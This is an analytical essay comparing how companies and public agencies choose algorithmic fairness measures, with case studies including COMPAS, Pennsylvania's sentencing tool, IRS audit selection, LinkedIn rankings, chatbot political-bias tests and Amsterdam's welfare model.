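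Veale and colleagues held their interviews in late 2016, when researchers were just publishing several of the best-known fairness measures, so agencies may work differently now. More recent interviews with agencies are scarce. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) draws on 11 interviews with public-sector practitioners. It treats deciding which data are relevant to someone's eligibility for benefits as a fairness decision, and examines who takes part in these decisions and how they communicate.

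### A non-profit lender

Kiva is a US non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. It has no shareholders but still has to attract lenders, and it uses a recommender system to suggest loans to them. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Participants discussed how to design search results and emails to be as fair as possible to either borrowers or lenders.

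Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues report that employees' roles often lead them to favour the people they work with most closely. Staff who support borrowers might point out that some borrowers struggle to take a good photograph, while staff who work with lenders know which photographs attract money. One participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the website, as some farmers' markets do with stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were fair or had the most impact.

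When each group had to pick three indicators of fairness, the most popular were how many loans get funded among those close to their deadline or target, and how many lenders return. A company would also count returning customers, but Kiva's employees said their reason was that more lending lets more borrowers get loans. Kiva is therefore somewhat like a planner who has to break even, because it wants to help borrowers but can help only as many as its lenders will fund. Smith's earlier study of Kiva found a similar conflict over risk. Ranking riskier loans higher would help borrowers in unstable markets, but if more loans defaulted, lenders would have less money to lend again.

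The workshops are weak evidence about how much an employee's department matters. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew about different stakeholders and told them whose interests to consider in each scenario. One of the researchers works at Kiva, and no borrowers or lenders took part, so employees had to speak for them.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) draws on interviews with job seekers, recruiters, recruitment agency employees and company representatives. Each could reasonably want a different measure. A job seeker who wants the same chance of reaching a recruiter as people from other groups is asking for equal selection rates, or for equal opportunity if the comparison covers only qualified people. A company that wants the candidates it sees to be equally suitable, whatever their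 group, is asking for predictive parity. The agency depends on both job seekers and companies, and will have to answer complaints from whichever side its chosen measure doesn't satisfy.

### Published principles

Many organisations publish principles for the ethical use of AI. Schiff and colleagues (2021) compared 112 of these documents from 25 countries, in a study summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). They recorded which of 25 ethical concepts each document mentioned, and scored how much it engaged with law and how widely its authors had consulted.

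Public bodies' documents gave disproportionate attention to economic growth and employment, whereas a social planner would weigh these against everything else that affects people's welfare. Companies' documents emphasised technical fixes and issues that affect clients. They also covered fewer ethical concepts, engaged less with law and involved less participation. Documents from non-governmental organisations covered the widest range of concepts.

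These differences show little about fairness measures. A bank and a benefits office that both promise fairness get the same score for that concept, even if the bank means predictive parity and the office means equal selection rates. Companies may also emphasise technical fixes simply because they build the products. No newer comparison of this kind seems to have examined which measures organisations commit to.

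### How far to trust designers' accounts

People tend to present themselves well in interviews, and these interviewees also had employers to protect. Veale and colleagues took notes instead of recording conversations, because public bodies often forbid recording and being recorded can make people less frank. Smith did the same at Spotify. Without recordings, it is harder for anyone else to check what an interviewee said. Researchers also found many participants through personal contacts and referrals, which probably favours people who already take an interest in fairness.

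Statements that make the speaker's employer look worse are the most believable. A lawyer, for example, has little reason to invent a claim that a lender reviews its models only because of legal risk. Statements that a team cares about fairness deserve more caution, although they may well be sincere. Almost all of Yan and colleagues' interviewees spent about 5% of their time on bias, yet most believed that the work was important and necessary.

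A company can also decide what to leave out of its account of itself. *Fairness On The Ground* describes the work of one team at Meta, which may not be typical of the company. Smith was an intern at Spotify during the interviews there. Such connections give researchers access, but may make them or their interviewees less willing to criticise the company.

Even internal records can mislead. Black and colleagues found that lenders write detailed reports for examiners to explain why they kept a model despite its unequal results. One engineer saw a large difference between lenders that want to show they are trying and those that want to find a better model. Both kinds of lender could produce similar reports, so a documented search for alternatives does not prove that the lender hoped to find one.

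Finally, designers may be wrong about their own systems. A tax modeller who excludes location can truthfully say that the agency does not select people for investigation by where they live, but the remaining variables might still lead it to pick people from some neighbourhoods more often. The modeller would have to compare the system's results across neighbourhoods to find out.

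## Comparable systems built by companies and by public bodies

Researchers can avoid relying on what designers are willing to say in interviews by comparing systems that companies and public bodies have built for similar tasks. For each system, they can record what it predicts, which fairness measure its builder used, who chose that measure and how openly. If incentives drive the choice, one would expect companies to favour predictive parity, which tends to go along with accurate prediction, and public bodies to worry more about mistakes that affect the people judged.

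Such comparisons can reveal a pattern of choices, but they can't show that the builders' motives caused it, because the data, the law and often the task also differ between builders. There are few pairs to compare, and most of what is known concerns systems that caused controversy or whose builders chose to publish. Exceptions are therefore especially useful, because a single public body that chooses as a company supposedly would is enough to refute the idea that the two always differ.

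### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a set of risk scores sold by Northpointe, a company now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The recidivism score runs from 1 to 10 and is meant to predict a new offence within two years. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

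ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with those people's later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for defendants the reporters could follow for two years. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

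| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated medium or high risk. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to be rated low risk. The first gap remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

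Northpointe replied that its score satisfied predictive parity, since flagged defendants of both races went on to reoffend at similar rates. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the two groups' different base rates. Both sides' arithmetic was broadly right, and the different base rates explain why they could not agree. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23% without missing any more reoffenders, Northpointe would have had to remove about 384 wrong flags. About 76% of flagged Black defendants would then have reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, so the score would no longer have satisfied predictive parity.

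*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a later reanalysis, reports that ProPublica's reporters kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%. Correcting this mistake changes the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's accusation.

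Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the dispute, treats the choice of error measure as a rhetorical strategy. This seems right, and it limits what the case reveals about Northpointe's motives. The company argued for predictive parity in response to an accusation, which shows which measure it was prepared to defend but not necessarily which one it had in mind when it built the score.

Northpointe was much less open about its formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company disclosed that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but called the calculations proprietary. Two years later the company, by then called equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questionnaire's 137 items were about people's needs and were not used in the risk score. Outsiders could not easily check this. They could measure the error rates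 only because Florida's open-records law covered the sheriff's office that used the score.

### Public tools judged by the same standard

Both companies and public bodies have relied on predictive parity. Chouldechova points out that it comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, and that researchers have applied it to both Northpointe's COMPAS and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. The federal courts developed the second tool themselves to help probation officers decide how closely to supervise people after release. According to ProPublica, Skeem and Lowenkamp, the latter an employee of the courts' administrative office, examined about 34,000 federal offenders. Black offenders had higher average scores, but the researchers concluded that bias was not the reason. The courts have no shareholders, yet they accepted the same kind of defence as Northpointe, which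 contradicts the expectation that predictive parity is a company's standard.

A risk tool can produce unequal errors even if no company built it. For *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), researchers at the Center for Court Innovation, a non-profit, built their own tool, tested it on 175,000 New York City defendants much as ProPublica had tested COMPAS, and found a similar kind of racial gap.

Among people COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, 61% of men but 48% of women reoffended, so a high score overstated women's risk compared with men's. ProPublica notes that Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, sold a separate test for women, which the county did not use. The builder and the buyer of a system can therefore make different choices about fairness.

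### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission, a public agency, to create a risk assessment for judges to use. The commission published five versions for public comment between 2015 and 2019 and held hearings on them. The tool adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and current offence, giving a total between 0 and 18. It does not use race.

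The most important change to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's risk assessment instrument was to the outcome it predicted. The *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) defined reoffending as a new arrest, or a return to prison for breaking the conditions of release, within three years. Witnesses objected that arrests are a poor guide to actual crime and reflect racial profiling by the police. The commission then switched to new convictions (Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). Convictions may also reflect unequal policing, but the switch shows that public comment can change what an algorithm predicts.

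In an outside review of the commission's tool, master's students at Carnegie Mellon University recommended using it only to identify low-risk people, because 48% of those it classified as high risk did not reoffend. The commission replied in *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) that the students had looked at only one kind of accuracy. It said that the tool had classified as high risk 77% of the people who did reoffend.

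| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 |
| Classified as high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 |

In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica used error rates to criticise a company, and the company answered with predictive values. The measures were reversed in Pennsylvania, where the students used predictive values to criticise a public body and it answered with an error rate. The Pennsylvania dispute was about accuracy for everyone rather than gaps between groups, but in both cases the builder defended itself with the measure on which its tool looked better, which seems to have little to do with profit.

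The commission was reluctant to say how many wrongly flagged people it would accept to catch one more reoffender. It called choosing cut-offs this way "political/unsystematic" and instead classed people as high or low risk if their scores were more than one standard deviation above or below the average. A statistical formula like this still produces a ratio of false positives to false negatives, whether or not anyone has considered it. In the table above, that ratio is about three to one. The commission eventually raised the high-risk cut-off from 10 points to 12 anyway, which reduced the share of people classed as high risk from about 16% to just under 5%.

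The commission's treatment of gender was closer to what the economic models recommend. About 35% of men and 26% of women in its data reoffended. Without gender in the formula, the share of women classed as high risk would have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%, and the share classed as low risk would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%, with almost no effect on men. The commission therefore kept gender, despite constitutional objections. Like the planner in Rambachan and colleagues' model, it used group membership to make its predictions more accurate, though it did not do so with race.

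Critics still objected despite this openness. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research organisation that had objected to two earlier versions, acknowledged the commission's attempt to address people's concerns but still regarded criminal history as a stand-in for race. The commission approved the tool by seven votes to two, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) finds that the testimony raised procedural fairness and due process as well as racial and gender bias. Choosing a different fairness measure would not have met all of these objections.

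The public process did change what judges see. Instead of a detailed risk score, the final version of the tool shows only a note recommending "Additional Information" for people at either end of the scale, without revealing which end. Pruss interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and commission staff, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Several called it useless or a waste of time. Her sample was small, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to take part, but the commission's own early analysis also found no effect on sentencing. The public process may have made the tool less harmful partly by reducing its influence.

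The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* now requires the commission to publish information on the tool's racial impact after its first year and to test its validity every three years. It does not set a maximum acceptable racial gap.

### Philadelphia's probation forecasts

Philadelphia's probation department made the choice that the state commission had tried to avoid. In 2005 the department approached criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania because it was supervising almost everyone in the same way and wanted to focus on people likely to commit serious crimes. From 2009 it used their forecasts to sort each new case into high, moderate or low risk. High risk meant a predicted charge within two years for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime.

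The researchers asked the department's leaders how much worse it was to miss a future serious offender than to supervise someone too closely, and the leaders first said 10 times worse. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that the resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could manage. After several attempts, the ratio came down to about 2.6 to 1.

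If a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive, it is worth flagging anyone whose chance of a serious offence is above 1/(1 + k). Changing k from 10 to 2.6 therefore raises the threshold from about 9% to about 28%. Roughly 10% of all cases led to a serious offence, so the leaders' first answer would have justified intensive supervision for many people of about average risk. These thresholds are only a rough guide to how the model behaved, because Barnes and Hyatt calculated their final ratio by dividing the number of false positives by the number of false negatives.

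The department lowered the ratio because it had worked out that it could supervise only about 15% of its cases as high risk, not because it had changed its mind about the harm of a missed offender. There is nothing improper about this, since a planner with the same staff would face the same limit. But the figure of 2.6 therefore reflects staffing more than how the department values public safety or probationers' freedom.

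The other side of the ratio, the cost of a false positive, is more troubling from a planner's point of view. Barnes and Hyatt describe it as an unnecessary use of the agency's resources, but the person on probation also faces more frequent visits and closer scrutiny. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) adds that people under closer supervision are likely to be caught breaking more of the technical conditions of their probation. On this published account, the department counted only its own costs, as the lender did in the earlier loan example, although the department had no profit to make.

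In the data used to build the third model, most of its high-risk forecasts were false positives. It flagged 18,812 cases as high risk, and 7,112 of these, or 38%, led to a serious offence. The model identified 61% of the cases that led to a serious offence, but only 35% when the researchers tested it on older cases that they had not used to build it.

The department did not require any of the four measures of fairness between groups. To the researchers, fairness meant consistency, so that two people with the same records would get the same forecast. But one of the stronger predictors was the person's postal code, which can stand in for race in a highly segregated city. The model also counted past charges, including those that had not led to a conviction. Some people in the department, which is part of the court system, would have preferred to use convictions, but the researchers thought that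 charges carried more information. Two public bodies in the same state therefore drew opposite conclusions about how far to trust records of unproven accusations.

Richard Berk, the statistician behind the forecasts, later advised officials on a separate pretrial tool planned for Philadelphia. He recommended including both race and postal code, but met resistance and expected officials to leave race out, according to City & State PA (2016). His advice is consistent with the economic models, but officials who answer to the public may find it unacceptable even if it would help them treat people more fairly.

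For Philadelphia's system, Barnes and Hyatt published the list of predictors, the error counts and the reasons for the cost ratio, whereas Northpointe kept its formula secret. Even so, the people Philadelphia rated did not always know about the algorithm. The New York Times' *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away* (2020) describes a man who had to report to a probation office every week and learned only from a reporter that an algorithm had rated him high risk.

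| | COMPAS | Pennsylvania sentencing | Philadelphia probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Company | State commission | City department and university |
| Target | New offence within two years | New conviction within three years (originally arrest) | New charge within two years, by seriousness |
| Measure the builder stressed | Predictive parity between races | Overall accuracy, by prediction and by outcome | Relative cost of the two kinds of error |
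| Who chose it | Company | Commission, after public hearings | Department's leaders |
| Formula | Secret | Public | Predictors and error counts public |

The company and the public bodies here differ most clearly in openness, not in the fairness measure. Neither public body adopted equal error rates between races, the standard ProPublica held the company to.

### Matching people to jobs

LinkedIn has explained its choice unusually clearly. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate two questions that companies often mix together: whether an algorithm treats members equally, and whether the product as a whole gives people equitable opportunities. They judge the algorithm by a form of predictive parity, so a given score should mean the same thing for members of every group. The company pursues equity through separate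 decisions about the product.

LinkedIn's framework fits the expected pattern, because a recommendation that predicts equally well for everyone is also good for business, and the framework leaves the costlier kind of fairness outside the algorithm. The framework also resembles equity irrelevance, the result that a planner should predict as accurately as possible and apply its social preferences afterwards. Whether LinkedIn resembles a planner therefore depends on how much it does about fairness after making its predictions, which the framework does not specify.

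An earlier LinkedIn system is an exception to this pattern. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a change to the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. The system reorders results so that the share of women and men near the top reflects their share among all candidates who match the search. This is much closer to equal selection rates among qualified people than to predictive parity. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no significant effect on business metrics, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of the tool. LinkedIn therefore used different fairness measures in different places, and adopted the more demanding one where doing so had little effect on its business.

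Austria's public employment service, the AMS, had a similar task but a different aim. It wanted to predict which jobseekers would find work so that it could spend its training budget where it expected the best results. People with good prospects would need little help, those in the middle would get most of the expensive training, and those with poor prospects would be sent to cheaper support. A private research company, Synthesis Forschung, built the model. Its short-term prediction was whether a jobseeker would get at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.

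The AMS published one of its formulas, which subtracted 0.14 from the log-odds of finding work for being a woman and a further 0.15 for women, but not men, with caring responsibilities. If a man had a predicted 50% chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman would have a predicted chance of about 47%, or 43% if she had caring responsibilities. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) connect the system to pressure on the agency to save money.

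The agency replied that the formula described discrimination in the labour market and did not endorse it. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction, and a planner might well use the same information. The decision rule is harder to defend, because a lower score could help a woman by moving her from the top group to the middle one, or harm her by moving her from the middle group to the bottom one. A planner deciding who should get training would also want to know how much the training would improve each person's chances, not only how good those chances are to begin with.

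Here the public body relied on accurate prediction and concern for its own budget, while LinkedIn had voluntarily adjusted its rankings by gender. From incentives alone, one would expect nearly the opposite. But recruiters' searches and state training budgets are very different, and the adjustment cost LinkedIn almost nothing.

The Austrian system was stopped on legal grounds rather than because of any fairness measure. In August 2020, the country's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using it from the start of 2021, before the planned national launch, on the grounds that it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A federal court overturned the ban that December. Three years later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled that decision and sent the case back, partly to settle whether staff made the decisions themselves or just followed the score.

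### What counts as an unbiased chatbot

Chatbots do not select people, so none of the four fairness measures applies to them directly. Their developers instead compare the answers that different users get. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compared answers across demographic groups in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers changed only the user's name in a request and checked whether the replies differed in ways that reflected harmful stereotypes.

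Political bias has no simple test, because conservatives and liberals tend to ask different questions. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested for it with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of how the chatbot handles political arguments.

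Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put more emphasis on symmetry. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which the company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. A second model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused only one of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic published the test so that others could repeat it, which makes the result easier to trust than a private one, but the company still chose the topics and the definition of even-handedness.

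The US government's definition is broader. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. Guidance from the White House budget office that December gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance relies mainly on contract terms and documents from vendors, and sets no minimum score for models.

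The two principles can conflict, as fairness measures do when base rates differ. Suppose one side's supporters make false claims on some topic twice as often as the other's. A chatbot that corrects every false claim will correct that side more often. To correct both sides equally often, it would have to let some false claims pass or object to true ones. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by using paired requests for each side's best case, but a federal agency that wants factual answers can't always take that approach.

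The companies' tests treat left and right symmetrically, while the government's order singles out one set of political ideas. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies cared only about their customers and governments cared about everyone. Commercial motives may well explain the companies' symmetry, since a chatbot that annoys half the population loses users, and both companies published their tests after the government had announced what it would buy.

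## Audits of what scoring systems are built to predict

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute compared different errors, but they agreed that the score should predict reoffending. Other researchers have examined what would happen if a company's health algorithm and a government's tax audit system had predicted something else. In both cases, the choice of target made a very large difference.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

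US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one that is typical of the industry and affects millions of patients. They found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

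Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care rather than how ill they were. Black patients have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm therefore rated them as needing less help. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

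An invented example shows why the usual fairness measures can miss this problem. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 500 patients. In each group, 100 patients have one chronic illness, 100 have two, and so on up to five. Care costs $1,000 per illness in group A but $750 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The hospital offers help to every patient whose predicted cost is at least $3,000, and its algorithm predicts cost perfectly.

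| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get help | 300 | 200 |
| Share of them who cost at least $3,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Share of patients costing at least $3,000 who get help | 100% | 100% |
| Share of patients with three or more illnesses who get help | 100% | 67% |
| Illnesses of a patient who costs $3,000 | 3 | 4 |

The algorithm predicts cost perfectly, so it satisfies predictive parity, equal opportunity and equal error rates. It fails equal selection rates, but only because the two groups are equally ill. If group B were sicker overall, the hospital could help the same share of each group and still turn away people in group B who were as ill as those it helped in group A.

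A lower threshold of $2,250 for group B would solve the problem in this example, but the hospital would have to measure illness to find that threshold. Real costs also track illness much less closely, so a lower threshold could correct the average difference between the groups and still miss many of the sickest patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient stand-ins for the thing that matters may be an important source of bias in many other systems.

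### Tax audits that looked for overclaimed credits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, makes a similar choice when it decides whom to audit. Many of its audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and can pay them more than they owe in tax. People who claim it may underpay in two main ways: by claiming a credit they do not qualify for, for example because a child does not live with them for enough of the year, or by understating their income. The IRS's main system for choosing EITC audits looks for overclaimed credits.

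Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, records that outsiders rarely see. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* explains that Treasury economists worked with the researchers after a presidential order required federal agencies to assess their effects on racial equity.

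The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Let b be this probability, and let Y = 1 if the IRS audited the person and Y = 0 if not. One estimate of the racial gap in audit rates is

Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b)

Someone with b = 0.5 counts half towards each group, which blurs the difference between them. The estimate is therefore too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same b. A second estimate measures how steeply the audit rate rises with b. It is too high if the audit rate rises with b even among people of the same race, perhaps because people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. Elzayn and colleagues found both patterns when they matched tax returns to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that include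 race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but in the researchers' main breakdown this explains about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap comes from different audit rates among EITC claimants. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, and it audited Black claimants more often at every level of unpaid tax.

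To find out why, the researchers used IRS audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show how much people underpaid whether or not they looked suspicious. They then simulated four ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants to audit.

| Basis for choosing claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
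| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed the most, it would meet predictive parity and equal error rates, as in Kasy and Abebe's argument, but it would still audit Black claimants almost twice as often as others. In the simulation, perfect prediction would narrow the gap in audit rates from 1.75 percentage points to 1.08. Predicting total unpaid tax instead would reverse the gap, with Black claimants' audit rate 1.26 points lower than that of others.

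The gap reverses because the two targets lead the IRS to different people. The EITC claimants who underpay the most tend to be business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Errors about children appear on about 27% of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16% for other claimants. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The IRS also seems to predict these errors less accurately for Black claimants, perhaps because the birth records it uses for them more often lack the father's details.

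Total unpaid tax is not obviously a fair target either, since it would lead the IRS to audit non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. A social planner would also consider how an audit affects the person audited. The IRS usually freezes the refund until the audit is over, which can be a serious hardship for a poor family, and being audited may discourage people from claiming credits they are entitled to.

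### Why the narrower target is cheaper

Auditing an EITC claimant with a substantial business costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would raise the share of these audits involving substantial businesses from 3% to 93%. On these figures, the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33.

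They conclude that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost. The table supports this, because each audit would find about $4,200 more and cost about $310 more. But an agency with a fixed audit budget could afford only about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits, and each would have to find more than $60,000 to match the total from the cheaper ones. This calculation is rough, partly because the agency would start with the worst cases and partly because it doesn't collect all the tax it finds. Still, it shows how an agency short of auditors could reasonably prefer the narrower target, even though the government would gain from hiring more auditors and pursuing the broader one.

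The way the IRS measures success may reinforce this preference. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the IRS tries to limit the share of audits that produce no change in tax. If someone doesn't reply to its letters, the IRS usually disallows the credit and counts the audit as a success. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The agency uses past results to plan future audits, so it may choose people who are unlikely to answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

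### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it promised to publish the results of two pilots. According to a letter on the Treasury Department (2024) website, the agency also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns and began choosing the most productive cases as returns arrived.

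The largest change was in the number of audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax watchdog, found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. One of the two pilots tests a new model for predicting whether people qualify for credits, so it keeps the narrower target. The other looks for false business expenses and tests whether auditing larger businesses would reduce the racial gap. TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting a goal for how far the gap should fall, and the agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

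The IRS does not seem to have published the pilots' results or newer audit rates by race. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that its audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. The agency is under pressure to find cheap audits and pursue overclaimed credits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of staff. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025.

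### Amsterdam's attempt to set a fairness goal first

Amsterdam chose a fairness measure before it used its model on real decisions. The model, called Smart Check, was meant to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes. City officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. They also knew how badly such systems could go wrong, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

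The city released its code and ran tests for journalists on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 35% | 53% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group | 14% | 18% |
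| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the standard of predictive parity, because their flags were more often wrong. The city rejected this standard as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. It chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This is good evidence that a public body can reject a measure that suits the decision-maker, and do so for a reason that a planner might give.

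Equalizing the city's measure would not have equalized false positive rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch share of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The chance would have been higher because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong.

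The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", and admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways. If staff had been more suspicious of some groups, both the model and the test of its fairness would have reflected that.

When the city first tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. In response, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and less to non-Western applicants who had. They did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating. This almost eliminated the difference in wrong flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap in how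 often flags were right. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

The city then tried the reweighted model on live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

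Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. It may be partly due to chance, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

### The objections in Amsterdam

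The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

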